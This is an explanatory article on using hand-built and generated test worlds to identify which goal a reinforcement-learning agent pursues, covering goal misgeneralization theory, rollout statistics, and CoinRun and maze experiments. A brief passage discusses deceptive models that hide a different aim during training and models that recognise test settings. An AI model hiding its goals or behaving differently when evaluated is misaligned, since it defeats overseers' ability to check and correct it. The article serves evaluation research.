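# Using generated test worlds to find out which goal an agent pursues

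## What is a decorrelated test world, and why would anyone need one?

A decorrelated test world is a simulated environment that researchers use to find out which goal a trained AI agent pursues. It separates two things that always occurred together during the agent's training, so the agent has to head for one or the other. The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The first such worlds were small mazes and arcade-style games that researchers altered by hand. Generative AI models can now produce explorable three-dimensional worlds from a written description, which could let researchers make these tests to order.

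Suppose a designer wants an agent that fetches red gems. She builds a few thousand training worlds with different hills, trees and walls, and in every one she puts a red gem at the door of a stone tower. The agent gets one point for touching the gem and nothing for anything else. After enough practice, it reaches the gem every time by a short route around any obstacles. The designer may be wrong to conclude that she has a gem-fetching agent, because an agent that walks to the tower door would touch the same gems and collect the same points. Ten thousand more worlds of this kind would not help her tell which goal the agent has, since each would also have its gem at the tower door.

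One different world would show which goal the agent pursues. In this world, the tower is on the far side of the valley, the gem is alone in a meadow, and the agent starts halfway between them. The agent will walk toward the gem if it seeks gems and toward the tower if it seeks towers.

The designer's *true goal*, which she wants and rewards, is reaching the gem. Reaching the tower is a *proxy goal*, one that leads to nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. A *cue* is any feature of the world that an agent could steer by, such as the red of the gem, the outline of the tower or a fixed corner of the map. The *policy* is the rule the agent has learned for turning observations into actions, and a *rollout* is one complete run of a policy in a world. If the agent competently walks to the tower in the meadow world, although training rewarded only reaching the gem,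 the result is *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, an agent that had always found a coin at the right-hand end of a game level generally ran past the coin when it was placed elsewhere.

### Why perfect training scores leave the question open

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the idea an exact form. They call each concrete layout of a world a level, $\theta$, and write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect there under goal $R$, with later reward counting for less. Let $R$ be the true goal and $\tilde R$ the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing when

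$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

which means that every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. A level distinguishes the two goals by a margin $C$ when at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best achievable true reward.

Suppose the gem is 20 steps from the start and each step of delay shrinks the reward by one percent. An agent that walks straight to the gem then earns $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82 points. In a training world the tower-seeker also earns 0.82, because the gem is at the tower door. In the meadow world it walks to the tower, stays there and earns nothing. The meadow world therefore distinguishes the goals by any margin below 0.82. A decorrelated test world is a distinguishing level that someone deliberately builds after training to test for a proxy they already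 suspect.

Adding a few such levels to training does not guarantee that the agent will learn to seek the gem. If one training world in 200 had its tower in the wrong place, a tower-seeker would lose at most 0.005 points on average. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if any policy within 0.01 points of it is good enough, a tower-seeker is as acceptable an outcome as a gem-seeker. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this more generally. Whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerance of the training process, there is a policy that passes training and still pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment.

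In the designer's worlds, that share is zero. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this condition goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that the two goals have exactly the same set of optimal policies in every training situation. The paper proves that if a training process may return any capable agent that does well in those situations, it may return one that pursues the other goal, and the difference appears only in a situation outside the training set.

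Both results show that a tower-seeker is possible, but neither gives a probability. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that the policy training produces depends on the learning algorithm's built-in preferences for some solutions over others, and on chance factors such as the random numbers from which training starts. There is some reason to expect agents to learn proxies fairly often. Langosco and colleagues argue that a proxy tends to be easier to learn than the true goal, because it may rest on simpler features or offer more frequent feedback along the way. A tower visible from across the map, for example, is easier to steer by than a gem the size of a fist. But this is an expectation about learning in general, so the designer still has to test her particular agent.

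They also say the problem can arise only if the training worlds are varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new worlds. An agent that has memorised a sequence of moves for a handful of maps will not competently pursue any goal in a new one.

### Wrong goal, wrong reward, or lost competence

An agent may fail to fetch the gem in the meadow world because it learned a proxy goal. Two other faults also produce a score of zero, and they need different fixes.

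The reward itself may have been wrong. Suppose the designer found contact with a gem hard to detect and instead rewarded the agent for standing within two metres of the tower door. An agent that walks to the distant tower is then doing what she rewarded. Such a flaw in the reward is called reward misspecification, and exploiting it is called specification gaming. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from this problem because it can occur even when the reward is correct. The designer can check which problem she has by scoring the test rollout with the training reward. If the visit to the tower earns points, she should rewrite the reward. If it earns none, the reward was sound, and she needs training worlds that separate the gem from the tower.

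The agent may also do poorly because it can no longer act competently, whatever its goal. This is called a capability failure. For example, the unfamiliar meadow might confuse the agent's vision, so that it circles or walks into a wall and stays there. A confused agent and one that seeks the tower both score zero, so we have to look at the path to tell them apart.

Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in one agent. In a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that it did not know at the start. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers then turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead left its view alone and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the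 spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the anti-expert past every obstacle and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe its own negative reward. The agent did less harm when it was stuck, because doing nothing, or acting at random, would usually have earned about zero.

The boundary between a wrong goal and lost competence is less settled than this example suggests. Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent gets low reward in the test world and follows a path that looks goal-directed. A path meets the second condition if it is more probable assuming the agent was optimising some reward function than assuming it was executing a fixed rule with no objective. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the test world, and they count it as capable if a little extra tuning would make it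 perform well there.

The two definitions can classify the agent's behavior in the gem example differently. Suppose the agent can detect red only against grey stone. It cannot see the gem in the meadow, so it walks smoothly and directly to the tower. Under the first definition, it has misgeneralized its goal. Under the second, this is a capability failure unless brief tuning would enable it to see the gem. The second, stricter definition seems better for testers, because an agent that cannot perceive one of the options has not chosen between them. It also takes more work to apply, because a recording of the walk is not enough to tell which kind of failure occurred.

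None of this assumes that the agent wants anything. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if it accomplishes that goal well in the setting at hand, whether or not the agent represents the goal internally or desires it. The same behaviour can be consistent with several goals. In the training worlds, the agent's behaviour is consistent with both "reach the gem" and "reach the tower".

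A lost gem does little harm, but the same structure turns up in systems that people use. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a language-model agent learned to search the web for factual questions, all of which carried a particular formatting tag. It then called the search tool for a mathematics problem when the tag appeared there. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues worry about far more capable systems. They compare a model that does what its designers intend with a deceptive one that hides a different aim to avoid a penalty. Both behave identically in training. A decorrelated test world may be of little use if the deceptive model can recognise the test, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. The method is more reliable for agents like the gem-fetcher, which follow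 a cue without hiding anything.

### Worlds from a prompt

In a simple game, moving a tower takes only a small change to the program. Langosco and colleagues made most of their tests this way, by modifying Procgen, a suite of arcade-like games with automatically generated levels. An agent that works from camera images of streets or kitchens needs a test world that resembles them. Someone has to model the objects, light them and program their behavior, which may take weeks, and then redo part of that work for each variation. There can be many variations. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 environments unlike those used in training.

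A *world generator* is a generative model that produces an interactive world, frame by frame, from a prompt describing the scene and the agent's actions. The agent's policy receives the current image and returns an action, such as a step forward. The generator computes the next image from the earlier images and that action, and the loop repeats until the rollout ends. Google's *Ask a Techspert* says this happens "with no game engine running in the background". No stored map records the position of an object such as a tower, so it stays in place only as long as the model keeps drawing it there.

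Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Genie 2*, presented a model that could keep a generated world consistent for up to a minute, though most examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. Its successor, Genie 3, generated worlds in real time from a text prompt, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, suggested using it to evaluate agents and explore their weaknesses. Genie 4, which Google DeepMind unveiled in October 2026, keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes and lets users change it by typing while it runs, according to The Indian Express's *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. With such a model, the gem designer could ask for a red gem in a meadow with a stone tower on the far ridge, then ask again with the tower on the left, in ruins, built of wood, or gone.

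Nobody appears to have published a complete study that uses a promptable generator to move a suspected proxy and identify an agent's goal. Researchers have suggested the idea in outline and built several of its parts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention generative environment models and world models among the places where one could train an agent on distinguishing levels, but their proposal concerns training, not testing. Parker-Holder and colleagues generated a forest with a red-doored house on one side and a blue-doored house on the other, and instructed SIMA, an agent that follows written commands in 3D games, to open each door. This is the right kind of choice, but the instructions specified which door to open, and the researchers were not looking for a proxy.

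Robotics has gone furthest in using generated worlds as tests. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) ran robot policies inside a simulator based on Google's video generator Veo in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), evaluation with Veo covers ordinary, unfamiliar and safety-related situations. For driving, *CounterScene* (2026) changes the behaviour of one critical road user inside a generative model and lets the rest of the scene respond. This is close to changing one cue while holding everything else fixed, but its purpose is to provoke unsafe driving, and it does not identify which goal the driving policy pursues.

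The case for generated test worlds therefore rests on evidence about the parts, and the strength of that evidence depends on two questions. The first is how well such tests reveal proxy goals. This is partly a matter of logic, since a walk to the tower may have several explanations even in a flawless world, and partly a matter of how good the generator is. Google DeepMind acknowledges on its *Genie 4* page that visual details and object permanence can drift, more noticeably in longer runs and after several complex edits. If a second tower appears beside the gem halfway through the rollout, the agent's path no longer shows what the designer thinks it shows. The second question is whether any world model can be used to evaluate policies reliably. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) observes that the existing uses in robotics do not directly answer this.

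The generator's own biases may also make some hypotheses impossible to test. These models learn from video, so they learn which things usually appear together. Suppose gems in the footage nearly always lay among ruins. When the designer asks for a gem in an empty meadow, the generator keeps drawing old stonework next to it. She can then test her agent against many proxies, but perhaps not against the tower, the one she suspected.

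## When does an agent's behaviour in a test world identify its goal?

An agent's walk to the tower is evidence about its goal only if an agent with a different goal would probably have gone elsewhere. The designer's training worlds don't meet this condition, because every policy that is best for reaching the tower is also best for reaching the gem. Her meadow world does, and it is what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a distinguishing level, because at least one policy that is best for reaching the tower earns a true reward more than the chosen margin $C$ below the best possible.

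With a margin of $C = 0.5$, some worlds are neither distinguishing nor non-distinguishing. Suppose one gem lies in the meadow, 20 steps from the start, and another lies at the tower door, 40 steps away in the opposite direction, and the rollout ends at the first gem. A tower-seeker earns $0.99^{40}$, or about 0.67, which is about 0.15 less than it would have earned by going to the meadow. This world falls between the two categories because the shortfall is more than 0 but less than 0.5. With $C = 0$, no worlds fall in between.

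A level can meet this definition and still fail to show which goal an agent pursues. Suppose two equally short paths lead to the tower, and a gem lies on one of them. Some of the best tower-seeking policies miss the gem, so the level is distinguishing, but others pick it up, so an agent that collects the gem may still be a tower-seeker. This is why the full name of the class is "possibly proxy $C$-distinguishing". Such a level is useful in training, where it penalises some tower-seekers. A test level is better if every policy that is best for the tower does badly on the gem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses this stronger condition to define goals that "substantially diverge", and the meadow world satisfies it.

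The definition is also one-sided, because it depends on whether seeking the tower reduces gem reward, but not on whether seeking gems leads the agent away from the tower. Suppose the designer puts one gem at the tower door and another in the meadow, equally far from the agent. A tower-seeker earns full reward, so the level is non-distinguishing and training on it would never correct the agent. It can still be a useful test, because an agent that keeps choosing the meadow gem is not seeking the tower. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar design, a grid with two equally short paths to the objective and a useless key on one of them. Across tests with such keys, these irrelevant objects systematically influenced the language-model agent's behaviour.

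### How much ten rollouts are worth

Real agents stumble, so the designer has to work with frequencies. Suppose that in the meadow world a gem-seeker reaches the gem first with probability 0.85, the tower first with probability 0.05, and neither with probability 0.10. For a tower-seeker the first two numbers swap. She runs ten rollouts and counts eight visits to the tower, one to the gem and one miss. The likelihood ratio compares how probable this record is under the two goals:

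$$\frac{P(\text{record}\mid\text{tower-seeker})}{P(\text{record}\mid\text{gem-seeker})}=\left(\frac{0.85}{0.05}\right)^{8}\left(\frac{0.05}{0.85}\right)\left(\frac{0.10}{0.10}\right)=17^{7}\approx 410\text{ million}.$$

By Bayes' rule, she multiplies her earlier odds by this number. Even if she had put the odds of a tower-seeker at one to a million, she should now put them at about 410 to one in favour. The miss contributes a factor of 1 because both kinds of agent miss equally often, so ten misses would have taught her nothing about the goal.

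In the training worlds, the gem and the tower are in the same place. Both kinds of agent reach that place with probability 0.90 and miss it with probability 0.10, so every factor is 1 and the ratio stays at 1 however many rollouts there are.

To get numbers like 0.85, the designer could train two reference agents in worlds where the gem and the tower are apart, rewarding one for gems and the other for towers. She could then count how often each outcome occurs for each agent in the test world. Langosco and colleagues mention a version of this method for finding how probable a path is under a given goal, but note that it is intractable to compute. The designer's task is much smaller because she only needs to count three outcomes for two goals.

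The calculation also assumes that the rollouts are independent once the goal is given. If the policy is deterministic and every rollout starts from the same spot in the same world, ten rollouts are one observation repeated, and ten tower visits give a ratio of 17 instead of $17^{10}$. A patch of glare might also hide the gem from that starting point, which would affect every rollout. The designer should therefore vary the start, the terrain and the light, and swap the positions of the gem and the tower.

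The assumption that there are only two hypotheses is harder to fix. An agent that heads for the tallest object in view would also reach the tower in about 85 percent of rollouts. The record is overwhelming evidence that the agent's goal is not the gem, but it does not favour "tower" over "tallest object".

An agent with the right goal may also walk to the tower because of a mistaken belief. If a hill hides the meadow gem, a gem-seeker that has only found gems at tower doors has good reason to look at the tower. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how an agent's beliefs limit what an observer can predict. In its example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly what each does for ordinary patients. Some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The system could hold either of two internal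 models that fit everything it did with ordinary patients, but it would choose opposite treatments for the new patients depending on which it held. If outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, the advantage it expects from one treatment over the other could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8.

This uncertainty is a reason to run the test instead of extrapolating from training. It also means the gem should be in plain view from the start, so that a gem-seeker doesn't have to guess where it is.

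### Separating several cues at once

The tower that the designer moved across the valley has several features that the agent could be using as cues: its outline, its grey colour, its height, its doorway, the high ground it stands on, the paving around it, and its position north of the start in every training world. When she moves the whole tower, most of these cues move with it. A single world with two destinations has only two possible outcomes, so it divides the candidate cues into at most two groups. With eight candidates, at least four predict the same destination, and that world can't distinguish between them.

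Three worlds are enough to separate all eight if she gives each cue a different pattern of placement across them. Each world has two sites, one with the gem and one without, and she puts every other cue either at the gem's site or at the other site.

| Cue the agent may follow | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gem | gem site | gem site | gem site |
| Outline of a tower | other site | other site | other site |
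| Tallest object | other site | other site | gem site |
| North of the start | other site | gem site | other site |
| Grey colour | gem site | other site | other site |
| Doorway | other site | gem site | gem site |
| High ground | gem site | other site | gem site |
| Paving | gem site | gem site | other site |

In World 3, for example, a squat grey tower without a door stands on paving in the north. The gem lies to the south, on a hill, next to a freestanding doorway and a pine taller than the tower. An agent that goes to the site without the gem in Worlds 1 and 2 and to the gem's site in World 3 has followed the tallest object, since no other cue in the table has that pattern. With $k$ such worlds there are $2^k$ possible patterns, so ten worlds could separate 1,024 cues.

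*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) has a similar result for a related problem in experimental design. It bounds the number of experiments needed to find all causal relations among $N$ variables, assuming no hidden variables, selection bias or feedback loops. If each experiment can randomise many variables at once, $\log_2(N)+1$ experiments suffice, but the bound is $N-1$ if each can randomise at most one. For eight variables, these formulas give four and seven experiments.

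The scheme that gives this saving ignores noise. "Outline of a tower" and "tallest object" differ only in World 3, so a single stray walk there would make the designer mistake one cue for the other. An agent that follows its cue with probability 0.85 does so in all three worlds only 61 percent of the time, so the designer needs several rollouts in each world. If she ran ten in World 3 and again counted eight, one and one, the ratio between those two cues would again be about 410 million.

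Repetition does not help with an agent that follows several cues together. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to height, greyness and north, and goes wherever it finds at least two of the three. The other site has the tallest object and is to the north in World 1, has the tallest object and the grey colour in World 2, and has the grey colour and is to the north in World 3. The agent goes to the other site every time, just as an agent following the outline of a tower would, even though it ignores that cue.

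This is a realistic worry. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* treats an agent's preferences as graded from the outset. Brown and Young, who wrote it, put maze agents in front of every pair drawn from 24 coloured shapes, which makes 276 pairs, and ran 100 rollouts per pair. They recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither. They then gave each object a score $s$ and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

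$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

In 89.7 percent of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. On this scale, the assumed tower-seeker's 17-to-1 preference is a score gap of $\ln 17$, or about 2.8. The record of eight visits to one suggests a gap of about $\ln 8$, or 2.1. Such an estimate is more useful to the designer than a single label because it can describe an agent that likes towers a lot and gems a little, but it requires many more than three worlds.

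A sensible compromise is for the researcher to use the coded worlds as a quick first screen, then check the leading cue with paired worlds that differ only in that cue. For example, an agent may seem to follow the outline of a tower. If it behaves the same way after the researcher replaces the tower with a grey cube of equal height, it was not following the outline.

### Telling a wrong goal from a confused agent

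All of this assumes that the agent is competently following something. To check that assumption, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path $\tau$:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R),\qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d).$$

In the left-hand sum, the path comes from an "agent" that optimises some reward function $R$. In the right-hand sum, it comes from a "device", a fixed rule $d$ that turns observations into actions. Each $\eta$ is a prior, the weight a particular goal or rule has before anyone sees the path. By this definition, a path looks goal-directed if the left-hand sum is larger.

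The method comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which starts with even odds between the agent and device explanations, so the probability of an agent is $p_{\rm agt}/(p_{\rm agt}+p_{\rm dev})$. Calling a system an agent here means only that the agent description works better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is cold, heat" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". The neural network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo was entirely reactive, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

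One way to calculate how probable a path is for a given goal is to model the agent as an imperfect optimiser. At each step, it takes one of the best actions with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. The path's probability is then averaged over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. An occasional wrong turn therefore does not rule a goal out.

Langosco and colleagues checked the formula on a 20-by-20 grid, using four kinds of path for which they already knew the right answer. Lower numbers in the middle two columns mean a better explanation.

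| Type of path | Cost as an agent, $-\log p_{\rm agt}$ | Cost as a device, $-\log p_{\rm dev}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, random steps unless the path meets the old route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

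The second row is goal misgeneralization. The goal-directed explanation is ahead there by 15.9 units in natural logarithms, or odds of about eight million to one. The third row is a capability failure, and the device explanation is narrowly ahead. The formula sorts all four cases correctly, but the check is easy. The researchers scripted these paths instead of taking them from trained agents, and a random walk is about the easiest kind of confusion to recognise. A confused agent that walked straight to a boulder, mistaking it for a gem, would look as purposeful as any other.

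Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define. A calculation with Orseau and colleagues' formulas shows that the choice of prior can change which explanation of the same path is more probable. Suppose an agent walks 15 steps straight north to a tower at the edge of the grid. If north was the only best move at each step, the path has probability 1/16 for an agent whose goal is the tower. A device that responds only to its last move and the square ahead could produce the same path by following the rule "keep going", and the mixture of all such devices gives the path a probability of about 1/816. If the tower is one of four equally weighted possible goals, the goal-directed explanation gives the path a probability of about 1/64, roughly 13 times that of the device mixture. With all 400 squares as possible goals, that probability falls to about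 1/6,400, and the device explanation is favoured by about eight to one.

A longer list of goals therefore increases the penalty for explaining the behaviour by any one of them. The designer can make the result less sensitive to the list's length by building a world in which the route to the tower bends around walls and ponds. "Keep going" then fails to predict the agent's path at the first obstacle, whereas "reach the tower" predicts every turn.

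The other difficulty is computing the best action for each candidate goal at every position the agent passes through. This is easy on a small grid with a known map. Langosco and colleagues say it quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments. A generated valley seen through a camera also has no list of positions to start from. In such a world, the designer will probably have to count destinations and add controls instead.

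The most useful control is a world with the gem and no tower. If the agent reaches the gem there in nine rollouts out of ten, it can see gems and walk to them. When the same agent passes the gem and goes to the tower in the meadow world, an inability to see or reach gems is not a good explanation.

Failure in the control is harder to interpret, because an agent that cannot see gems will wander about, but so will one that sees the gem and pursues only towers. A world with the tower alone would show whether the agent can still walk to anything. To find out whether it can see gems, the designer could briefly fine-tune it on fetching them, as the stricter definition of goal misgeneralization suggests, and observe how fast it improves.

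*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a measure with this kind of control built in. It compares an agent's performance with what the agent could achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 1 means the agent uses them fully for the task, and 0 means it does no better than random action. Suppose the agent reaches the gem in 90 percent of rollouts when the gem is alone and 10 percent when the tower is present, while random wandering reaches it in 5 percent. On a linear scale, the agent's score for gem-seeking when the tower is present is $(10-5)/(90-5)$, or about 0.06. A clumsy gem-seeker that reached the gem in 50 percent of rollouts in both worlds would score 1. The measure requires an estimate of capability that is separate from the agent's willingness, and the designer has no such estimate for an agent that ignores gems even when they are alone.

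### What behaviour can never settle

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Several reward functions often fit the behaviour equally well, even with infinite data (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study what would remain unknown if the designer could run every test she liked, with a flawless agent and no noise. They separate harmless reasons for the ambiguity between reward functions from one that an experimenter can address.

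*Representational unidentifiability* comes mostly from the choice of units for rewards. For example, four places might have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An agent that maximises one set behaves exactly like an agent that maximises the other in every possible world, so both sets describe the same goal.

No number of experiments can rule out that an agent values all places equally. Every action is equally good for such an agent, so it might happen to walk to the tower every time. Similarly, any behaviour is optimal under a reward for doing exactly what the agent did. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) excludes such rewards by letting the reward depend only on chosen variables, such as the agent's position, and not on its actions. Neither possibility matters much to a tester, because neither predicts where the agent will go next.

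*Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two rewards would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but not in any world the experimenter has tried. Amin and Singh's example is an agent that always takes the shortest path to a place $x$. It may value only $x$, or it may also place a smaller value on $y$, which lies on one of the shortest paths. A second maze with different walls can show that $y$ has value. In a third maze, the agent goes to $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, which gives a rough estimate of their relative value.

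An experimenter who can build any world can remove this kind of uncertainty quickly. Amin and Singh's procedure pairs up the places and gives the agent a choice in each pair between staying and moving to the other place. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and eliminates half of the candidates for the best place, so ten experiments find the best of 1,024 places. The same method finds the worst. At each remaining place, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst place. She adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows how much that place is worth to the agent. For $d$ places and a precision of $\epsilon$, the number of experiments grows as $\log(d/\epsilon)$.

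The procedure needs worlds in which a single action can take the agent from any place to any other, and Amin and Singh call this control unrealistic. They therefore also study an experimenter who can choose only from a fixed set of worlds, such as mazes with different walls. In tests on a grid of 100 squares, where the most valuable square was worth 10, even the best of many attempts with a single maze had an average error above 5. Using more mazes helps, but the experimenter cannot distinguish two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every world in her set. For someone who relies on a world generator, that set contains only the worlds the generator will actually produce.

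One can always think of another goal that a test would not rule out. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) illustrates this with a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese. The mouse may want that particular cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and each of these goals can be divided further. The paper concludes that goal-directedness is only a sign of how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property that one can measure.

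That is a good objection to claiming that an agent's goal is the gem and that no finer description is possible, but it is much weaker against a comparison of named alternatives. The prediction that the agent will go past the gem to the tower when both are in view can turn out to be false, and the designer can act on it without deciding what the agent ultimately wants.

Some of the finer distinctions between goals matter in practice. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a model learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The model may learn to report whether the code is correct or to report what the engineer would say. These two goals lead to different answers only when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to detect.

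The gem designer has the same problem if her agent has learned to fetch whatever she would take for a gem. She can plant a glass copy that would fool her and record which object is which, but she can do this only for mistakes she knows she makes.

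## What have hand-built test worlds revealed about small reinforcement-learning agents?

Researchers have mostly used hand-built test worlds on small agents in simple games. These tests have often shown that an agent does not pursue the object that earned its reward. They have been less reliable in showing what it pursues instead. Several early interpretations changed after someone built another test.

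Langosco and colleagues started this work with four tests in modified Procgen games. Their agents were neural networks that received only the game's image, and most trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps.

### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right end. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to a random reachable place, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin.

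It is hard to tell how often this happens, because an agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them, only slightly more often than a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right, which collected it in 55.50 percent.

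Sampling error on 50,000 levels is only about 0.2 percentage points, so the agent's lead of 3.63 points is not luck. But the lead is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing coins. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one of their rollouts, the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is in view behind it.

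A fairer baseline is the same agent in a level where the coin is invisible, because that agent has the same skills. Shah and colleagues ran this control in their own replication, which used a different training algorithm, a network with memory and ten random seeds. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues computed an invisible-coin baseline too, but their agent missed the coin less often than the baseline rate, so it may have been slightly drawn to coins.

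The failure was easy to reduce. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably in the test. Based on Armstrong and colleagues' figures, an agent that only runs right misses about 45 percent of randomly placed coins, so it would lose about $0.02\times0.45$, or 0.9 percent, of its reward in training. Training was evidently sensitive to a loss that small. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position evenly across only the last 20 percent of each training level, and the resulting agent still found coins anywhere.

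This remedy may not work everywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, placing the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. They enlarged the region step by step, and the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. When few levels distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary random sampling.

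### A wall the agent could walk through

If the coin is moved and the agent runs past it, the test shows that the agent is not seeking coins, but not what it is seeking instead. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, beside a tall wall. The test levels still had that wall at the far right, so an agent that moves right would end up in the same place as one that heads for the wall.

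There was reason to suspect that the agent was pursuing the end wall. The training method that Langosco and colleagues used produces an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. The actor learns to make moves that lead to higher estimates. The researchers recorded the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also traced which parts of the image most affected the estimate, and found that the end wall influenced it at least as much as the coin did.

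They then built a level whose end wall the agent could walk through. An agent whose goal is to be at the wall should stop there or come back after passing through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. In a typical rollout, the critic's value estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the agent did not stay there.

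If the 114 cases are independent, we can be 95 percent confident that the agent stops at such walls less than about 2.6 percent of the time. "Move right" therefore predicts its behaviour much better than "go to the wall". The result is a little less decisive than it looks, though, because each training level ended when the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so the agent never practised stopping there. An agent that heads for a wall it sees might also walk straight through it. A level with the tall wall on the left would be a cleaner test, because the two goals would require opposite moves from the first step.

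The critic's estimates show that looking inside an agent, instead of running behavioural tests, can mislead. A researcher who had examined only the critic would have concluded that the goal was the wall, and would have been wrong about where the agent goes.

### An agent with two goals

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then placed the cheese at random. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

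Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a related agent, which Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. They ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept only those where the cheese was outside that region and the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner because the paths to them separated at some square. In the remaining 5,239 rollouts, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. Accidental pickups matter much less here than in CoinRun, because the agent had to leave the route to the corner to get the cheese.

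This agent usually goes to the cheese, but it sometimes walks past the cheese to the corner. To test whether it does so at random, Mini and colleagues tried to predict its choice from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision point to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4 percent of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4 percent of the time, so using the distances removes a little over a third of the errors. This is good evidence that the choice depends on the maze, though it leaves many choices unexplained.

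Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps. If two pieces of cheese are the same number of steps away, the agent is more likely to go for the one that looks closer in the image. They conclude that the agent has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. They found mostly the same pattern in over a dozen agents trained with different cheese regions.

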